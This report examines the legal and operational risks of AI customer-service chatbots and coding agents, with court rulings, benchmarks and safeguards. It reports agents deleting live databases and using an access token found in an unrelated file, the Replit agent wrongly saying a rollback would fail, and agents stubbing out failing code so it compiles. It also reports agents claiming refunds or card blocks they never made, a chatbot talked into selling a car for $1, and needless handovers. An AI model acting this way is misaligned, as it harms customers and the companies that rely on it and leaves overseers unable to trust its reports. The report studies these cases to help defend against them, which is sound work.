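A higher court reached a similar result in May 2026. A chatbot run by Aesthetify, a German beauty clinic company, wrongly described the company's two managing directors as medical specialists. The rest of the website never made that claim, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that sued. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots*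 (2026) adds that it didn't matter what data the chatbot had learned from.

The Hamm case goes further than Moffatt because it shows that a company can face a case before anyone has relied on the error. The claimant was an organisation, not a customer who had lost money, and the court used a law against misleading commercial practices to order the company to stop making the false claims. The judgment was not final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

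In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), the court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. A disclaimer under the chat window saying "AI can make mistakes" may therefore protect a company less than it hopes.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took a different view in January 2026, when it dismissed a claim against the developer of an AI app. The app had given a user the wrong address for a university campus and promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone. The court held that an AI system can't act as anyone's agent and that the app's promise did not express the developer's intention. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* says that developers in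 China must warn users clearly and take reasonable measures for accuracy, but need not guarantee it. The app was a general assistant, and its promise was unrelated to anything the developer sold. A shop whose chatbot explains the shop's own refund policy would find it harder to argue that the answer wasn't its own.

DLA Piper knew of no similar US ruling as of June 2026. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars a company that used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or partly someone else's fault.

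The UK regulator's position is close to the tribunal's. The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) holds a business responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplies the agent. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding, but the consumer law behind it is. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, which for a retailer with £50 million in sales is £5 million, far more than the refunds at stake in most chatbot errors.

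### When a chatbot's promise binds

The details vary by country, but four questions usually matter.

**Authority.** Under the legal rule of apparent authority, a company is bound if it leads customers to believe that a representative may agree to something, even if its internal rules say otherwise. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law article from Syracuse University, applies this rule to service bots. The Hangzhou court objected that software can't be an agent, but that may not help a company much, because a court can reach the same result by treating the bot's answer as the company's own statement, as the Hamm court did.

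**Mistake.** A customer who knows a price is an error generally can't enforce it. In a Singapore case decided on appeal in 2005, a website listed printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The courts found that the buyers knew it was a mistake and ruled that the seller didn't have to supply the printers at that price.

**Contracts made by software.** Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a company's software can form a contract with a customer. It can also form one with another company's software, even if no person reviews the exchange. A company therefore has a weak defence if it argues that no employee approved the contract. But the act doesn't settle whether a particular reply was an offer.

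**Consumer protection.** A misleading statement can break the law even if it isn't part of the contract. In the UK, what a business tells a consumer about a service can also become a contract term if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy.

Two invented cases illustrate those questions. In the first, a chatbot tells a customer that the return period is 60 days when it is actually 30. In the second, a user tells a car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he writes, then offers $1 for a new car, and the chatbot accepts.

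| Question | 60-day returns | $1 car |
|---|---|---|
| Would a reasonable customer think the chatbot could say this? | Yes, explaining the policy is its job | Probably not |
| Should the customer have noticed a mistake? | No, many shops allow 60 days | Yes, and he caused it |
| Can a contract form through software? | Yes, if the customer then buys | In principle, but the mistake should defeat it |
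| Did the company mislead the customer? | Yes | No, he misled the chatbot |
| Likely result | The company pays | The company can refuse |

Many real disputes will fall in between. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a question posted to a British legal advice forum in February 2026 about a chatbot that had invented an 80% discount. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. Some shops sell goods at 80% off in a clearance, so the answer might depend on what the goods were and how the customer obtained the offer.

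The legal basis of a claim also affects how much the customer can recover. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put the customer back where they would have been without the false statement, so a full refund may be enough if the seller cancels promptly. A binding contract would entitle the customer to the goods at the promised price, or to the extra cost of buying them elsewhere.

A company can take on a legal duty through its chatbot even if the chatbot promises nothing. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a customer's message may itself trigger a legal process, such as a payment dispute. If the chatbot replies but doesn't pass the message to staff, the company may miss a deadline it doesn't know about.

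### The policy that Cursor's chatbot invented

A company can also lose customers over a wrong answer, even if no one makes a legal claim. In April 2025, a support chatbot called Sam told a user of the coding tool Cursor that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News before co-founder Michael Truell corrected it.

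Programmers often use more than one computer, so anyone who believed the answer had a reason to cancel. Comparing the answer with the policy pages would not have caught the error, because no page covered the subject. For questions the policy doesn't answer, a chatbot's approved reply should be to hand the customer over to a person.

### How often service agents break the rules

No public figures show how often deployed chatbots misstate policy. Researchers instead test AI agents by giving them a rulebook, access to a mock customer database, and a second AI model that plays the customer. Many of these tests count a task as successful if the database ends up correct.

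*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for a fictional bank, with 97 tasks and 698 policy documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules require the agent to cancel it. In March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5% of tasks. Even when agents received the right documents, the best result was 39.7%, so much of the difficulty lay in applying the rules. The top score has since risen to 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. That ranking may not include the newest models, because Artificial Analysis has replaced the test in its main index, according to The Code.

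An AI agent can leave the database correct and still treat the customer improperly. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the result and the process separately on 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields. In one example, a customer reports a wrong cash withdrawal by chat. If the bank requires written confirmation, US rules require it to tell the customer so and give an address. An agent that files the dispute without doing this gets the right result but fails on process.

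Across seven models, 69.3% of runs reached the right result, but only 13.8% also followed the required process. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%. The standard is strict, since a single minor breach fails the run. Most of the models are also no longer among the strongest. On 120 runs used to tune the AI judge, it was no harsher than a human expert, passing 33 on process while the expert passed 27.

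Voice agents make more mistakes when callers pressure them. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested 11 voice agents on simulated phone calls. One rule required the agent to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. The agents handled 13 of 33 calls correctly when callers were impatient, but only 1 of 33 when callers demanded a replacement without a freeze. A review of the failures found at least 27 clear cases where an agent's words didn't match its actions. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that a card is blocked, the customer will stop worrying about it.

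Older tests also have faults. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined how three models from 2025 handled simulated airline and shop customers and found violations behind 27% to 78% of the reported successes. But Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline test, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

Current models do much better, though they still break rules. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* covers 657 office workflows with business rules, not just customer service. Gemini 4 Neon, the leading model, completed 94% of the objectives but scored 79.3% once rule violations counted against it. A company that measures only completed requests would miss those violations.

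### Frequent small losses and rare serious ones

Most wrong answers cost little. In the earlier example of 500,000 chats a year, errors in 1% of them cost $75,000 in total, an average of $15 each. That average excludes wrong answers about safety, health or money.

Suppose five of those 500,000 chats wrongly tell a customer that a snack contains no peanuts. If one in 50 such answers leads to a serious injury that costs the company $3 million, the expected loss is $300,000 a year, four times the loss from all the routine errors. As with missed money-laundering alerts, a small random sample of chats would almost certainly contain none of the five.

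The company should therefore select these chats by subject. Questions about allergies, medicine doses, gas smells, product recalls and investments should get a fixed reply or go to a trained person, even if the chatbot does well on average. PYMNTS notes that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has warned its members about hallucinations and about agents that act beyond what the user intended.

### Agents that refund, rebook and negotiate

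When a chatbot can only answer questions, an employee still handles the refund and can catch the chatbot's error. An AI agent that issues the refund itself removes that check, and some of its actions are hard to undo. If it cancels the wrong flight, the airline may have sold the seat by the time the passenger notices.

An AI agent that can pay out money also attracts people who look for weaknesses in it. Suppose an agent can refund up to $50 without approval, and someone discovers that it refunds anyone who reports a lost parcel. He posts the trick online, and over a weekend 3,000 people use it to claim $50 each. The company loses $150,000, even though every refund is within the limit. If the agent's total refunds were also limited to $5,000 a day, the company would lose $10,000.

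Prices need a hard minimum too. The sales system should give a negotiating agent the lowest acceptable price for each quote and reject anything lower. As with payment limits, an instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough.

### Approved text for prices and rights

Answers should come from approved policy text, but a chatbot with access to that text can still get the answer wrong. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the right page and still gave the wrong rule. For prices, refunds, cancellation and warranties, the model should choose an approved paragraph and a script should insert it word for word. The website should display that paragraph from the same file, so that the chatbot's wording and the website's can't differ.

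The model can still choose the wrong paragraph, or state a rule correctly and misapply it. If a deadline is 30 days from delivery, ordinary code should calculate the customer's last day from the delivery record. Another script can compare every amount, percentage and date in a draft reply with the order and the price list, and block the reply if any differ. This independent check adds almost no delay, but it won't catch a promise without a number, such as "you're fully covered".

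### Rule checks and caps outside the model

Software between an AI agent and the company's systems can refuse actions that break a rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested this with simulated airline and retail customers. The checks blocked at least one action in 68 of 600 airline runs and 131 of 1,368 retail runs. The most common fault was trying to act without a required check or the customer's consent, and others included ineligible cancellations and invalid refunds. Among runs with a blocked action, the agent still completed the task in 76% of airline runs and 82% of retail runs.

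The same software can enforce caps per refund, per customer and per day. Someone should also monitor the reasons the agent records. If the agent normally records "lost parcel" for 20 refunds a day and suddenly records it for 200, the company should suspend lost-parcel refunds before the total reaches the daily cap.

### Confirmation before a commitment

Before an agent changes a booking, the customer should see the exact change and agree to it. In the main version of the test by Yu and colleagues, the agent could only prepare a draft. Separate software submitted the draft only if the customer had confirmed the details and they still matched.

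Customer confirmation prevents only some errors. When Yu and colleagues compared it with letting one model submit directly, leaving out the rules about submission itself, 20.8% of runs were fully correct with confirmation and 18.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confirmation catches a wrong date or passenger name, but it doesn't make the agent give required notices. It also won't protect the company from a mistake in the customer's favor, such as an 80% discount, because the customer will confirm it.

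After a booking is changed or cancelled, the booking system should send the confirmation message, not the model, so that customers are told a booking is cancelled only if it is.

### Handover to a person

Some messages should go to an employee regardless of how the chatbot classifies them. These include reports of injury or fraud, payment disputes, complaints, legal threats and cancellations that the system can't process. The company should record when the customer first wrote, since a legal deadline may start then, and the employee should see the whole chat.

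Frequent unnecessary handovers leave employees answering easy questions while urgent ones wait. In one task from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a company had removed a service from a customer's plan by mistake. All 20 models correctly restored it, but when the customer asked for the reason, most sent her to a manager instead of explaining. Companies should count both unnecessary handovers and missed ones.

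### Reading transcripts

The CMA expects someone with appropriate experience to review exchanges and complaints regularly. Reviewers should read a small random sample of chats, but spend most of their time on those that mention money, deadlines or guarantees, and on those where the customer pushed back, given how the voice agents performed under pressure.

The reviewer needs the policy that applied on the day of the conversation and the log of the agent's actions. The transcript alone isn't enough, because an agent can write "I've refunded your $80" without having issued the refund.

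### A rule for honouring errors

Employees should know before the first dispute which mistakes the company will honour. A simple rule is to honour any answer that a reasonable customer would have believed and acted on, up to a set amount, and to send larger claims to a manager. If the customer obtained the offer by trickery, or the price was obviously wrong, the company can cancel the sale, refund any payment and explain why. It should keep the full chat in either case.

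Honouring a chatbot's error is usually cheap. If it wrongly told 1,200 customers they had 60 days to return a purchase, and 90 of them returned something late at a loss of $40 each, the total would be $3,600. Contesting a single claim could cost more than that, yet Air Canada went to a tribunal over less than C$900.

After paying the customer who complains, the company should also search its transcripts for everyone who received the same answer and tell them the right rule, including the customers who were told they had only 14 days and gave up.

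## Software changes and IT operations

The cost of an IT error includes the losses of every function that depends on the affected system. If an AI agent deletes the customer database, the chatbot, invoicing and the sales team all stop at once, whereas a chatbot that misstates a refund rule affects only the customers who ask about refunds. Agents are also unusually common in software and IT, according to McKinsey's 2026 survey.

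Faulty code can pass review, run normally for weeks and then fail when it meets unusual data or heavy traffic. A command can do damage immediately, for example by deleting data or changing who can read it. A company can test code before release, but it can only try to restore data after a deletion. Damage from a command can also go unnoticed. An agent told to fix a failed connection might open a customer database to the internet, and nobody would check the change because the connection works again.

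### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. Most details come from his posts, though Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

Lemkin had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025), and had declared a freeze on all changes. Both were only written instructions. The agent could still reach the live database because Replit did not yet automatically separate the live and development databases.

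Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When he asked why, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries returned empty results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates explanations of its own behaviour the same way it generates any other text.

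The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He recovered the data anyway, reportedly within a couple of hours, and Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes (The Stack, 2025). If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records he could have restored. After an incident, staff should get recovery advice from the vendor's documentation or support team, not from the agent that caused it.

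Replit then began separating development and live databases automatically, improved its rollback, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. Both the founder of PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts of the incident.

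*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives founder Crane's account. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a test version of the system. When it ran into a login problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for software) it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The volume held live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

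The rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive commands in Git, a tool that stores versions of code. It didn't mention storage volumes.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, complaining that Railway's tokens had no limits and that its backups were in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens existed but conceding that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway also kept separate offsite backups and had recovered the data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

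Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. That interface now has the same delay, which would also have helped with human mistakes. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer reported deleting the wrong live volume 11 days before the PocketOS incident, and Railway's staff replied that the deletion was permanent.

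### Disputed outages at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and says any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one cost-reporting service in one of Amazon's 39 regions.

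Both accounts could be right. Excessive permissions can explain how a tool was able to delete a live system, but not why it did so. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a sensible remedy under either account.

In March 2026, Amazon's shop went down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that someone deleted that reference before the engineering meeting. Amazon says that AI-written code caused none of the incidents it reviewed and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

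Amazon calls this a user error too, but it is also a clear case of someone acting on AI output without checking it against a current source. A company that counts only failures of AI-written code would leave it out.

### What the other evidence can show

Some large outages have no known link to AI-made changes. In November 2026, a Microsoft 365 outage lasted more than 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that the defect behind it entered Microsoft's networking servers in July and went unnoticed until heavy traffic exposed it. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved.

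AI may still have played an indirect part in other failures that month. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) describes IT teams rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and causing outages with some of the fixes. Microsoft's November release fixed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

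It is hard to tell how common AI-made failures are. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organisations had outages because of AI code. That figure doesn't distinguish a company with one outage in 10,000 changes from a company with one a week. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker, but a failure rate can't be calculated from failures alone. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security software.

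### The Bun rewrite

The best evidence that a company can ship AI-written code without a person reading every line comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software. In May 2026, its creator, Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 64 copies of Claude, working at once, converted 535,496 lines in 11 days, for around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the result.

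Bun's existing tests check what the program does and are written in a different language from both the old and new versions, so they could run unchanged on the new one. On Linux they make more than 1.38 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner accepted the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were running.

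Other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong, and they caught several memory errors in code that looked fine. Sumner read much of the code too, but spent most of his time watching for faults in the process. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced some failing functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

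By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the rewrite introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. In one, the translation put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from finished releases, so the program worked in development but failed for users. In another, a placeholder number cut the program's capacity for long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. That is few faults for a change this size, but the team had time to find them because it didn't issue a numbered release when it accepted the code.

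### When tests can replace reading

Tests worked so well for Bun because the new version had to behave like the old one, so the correct results were already known. The tests also predated the new code, so a misunderstanding in writing the code couldn't carry over into the tests. A bank moving its interest calculations to a new system can likewise run both systems on last year's accounts and compare every result, which is far more reliable than having someone read the code.

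A new feature has no old version to compare with. Suppose a shop asks an agent to allow refunds for 30 days after delivery. The agent wrongly counts from the order date, then writes a test that does the same. A customer orders on March 1, receives the parcel on March 10 and returns it on April 5, which is 26 days after delivery but 35 days after the order. The shop refuses the refund, and the test passes. More tests from the same agent could all repeat the mistake.

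The expected results should therefore come from someone who knows the rule and hasn't seen the code. For the shop, ten dated examples from the returns manager might be enough. Another agent can turn them into tests, but the coding agent must not be able to edit the tests. A script should also block any change that reduces the number of tests that run.

Planted errors can show how well tests catch faults, just as they can for reviewers. A team can put 50 small faults into a copy of the code, such as a limit of 31 days instead of 30, and count how many make a test fail. If 30 of the 50 do, the tests catch about 60% of faults like these.

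Even good tests cover only what somebody thought to test. A person should still read changes to payments, access rights, deletion and personal data.

### Code review under rising volume

For most software, the main check is a colleague who reads each proposed change, or pull request, before it is added to the program. AI is pushing reviewers closer to the limit of what they can check. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, reports that heavy AI users open 52% more pull requests than colleagues who use it less. Heavy users may have been more productive anyway, so AI may not explain the whole difference. If a team that spends 30 minutes on each review receives 52% more changes, with the same total review time it can spend only about 20 minutes on each.

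Each change may also need more review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI-generated contributions went through more rounds of review than human ones, and a study in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones. A reviewer who spends 15 of those 20 minutes on minor comments has five left to check whether the change could lose a customer's order.

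A company can save time by sorting changes according to what they could break. A spelling correction on a help page can go out after automatic tests, while a change to the login system waits for review by an engineer who knows that system. A script should sort the changes by the files and permissions involved, because a risky change could appear as routine in an agent's own summary.

### Separate systems and narrow access

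Agents should write and test code on a copy that has no connection to live data. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a developer who told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test folder contained 614 links to live folders, and when the agent cleaned up the test folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. A separate login without permission to change the live files would have prevented the deletion.

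An agent's access should cover only its current task and expire afterwards. Read-only access is usually enough for investigating a fault. Since the PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, companies should also remove old tokens from every machine where agents work.

### Approval and delay for irreversible commands

Written rules did not prevent the deletions at Replit or PocketOS. The system that holds the data should refuse to delete anything until a person approves the deletion with a login the agent doesn't have.

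The hosting system should also send the approval request. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it had asked for permission to delete a staging volume, an engineer might well have agreed. A request from the hosting system could have shown that the volume belonged to the live application and when it was last backed up.

Companies should require approval for only a few kinds of command, such as deleting data, widening access or changing backup settings. An engineer who has to approve 200 routine commands a day will probably approve a dangerous one as well. A 48-hour delay before deletions become permanent gives the company time to recover data if an engineer approves a deletion by mistake.

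### Backups the agent cannot reach

Backups belong in a separate account that no agent can access. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, and the backup failed too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The producers postponed the premiere. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of work.

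IT staff should regularly restore a backup to a spare system, record how long it takes, and check how old the newest usable copy is. With nightly backups, a company can lose up to a day of orders, and the sales department should decide whether that is acceptable.

### Gradual release with automatic reversal

A new software version should go to a small share of users first. Suppose a shop takes 10,000 orders an hour, and a faulty change makes 5% of them fail. If every customer gets the change and staff notice after three hours, 1,500 orders fail. If only 1% of customers get it, about five orders fail in the first hour.

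Software can then reverse the change without waiting for a person. If orders normally fail once in 1,000, three failures in 100 would almost never happen by chance. A rule that restores the old version after three failures would catch this fault within the first hour about 88% of the time.

Restoring the old code doesn't restore data that the new code has overwritten, so teams should keep the old records in place until they have confirmed that the change works. Gradual release also misses faults that take months to appear, like the one at Microsoft.

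Urgent security fixes leave less time for testing, because attackers may exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. Running a fix on a few servers for an hour is still enough to show whether it stops those servers from working, and it delays the full release very little.
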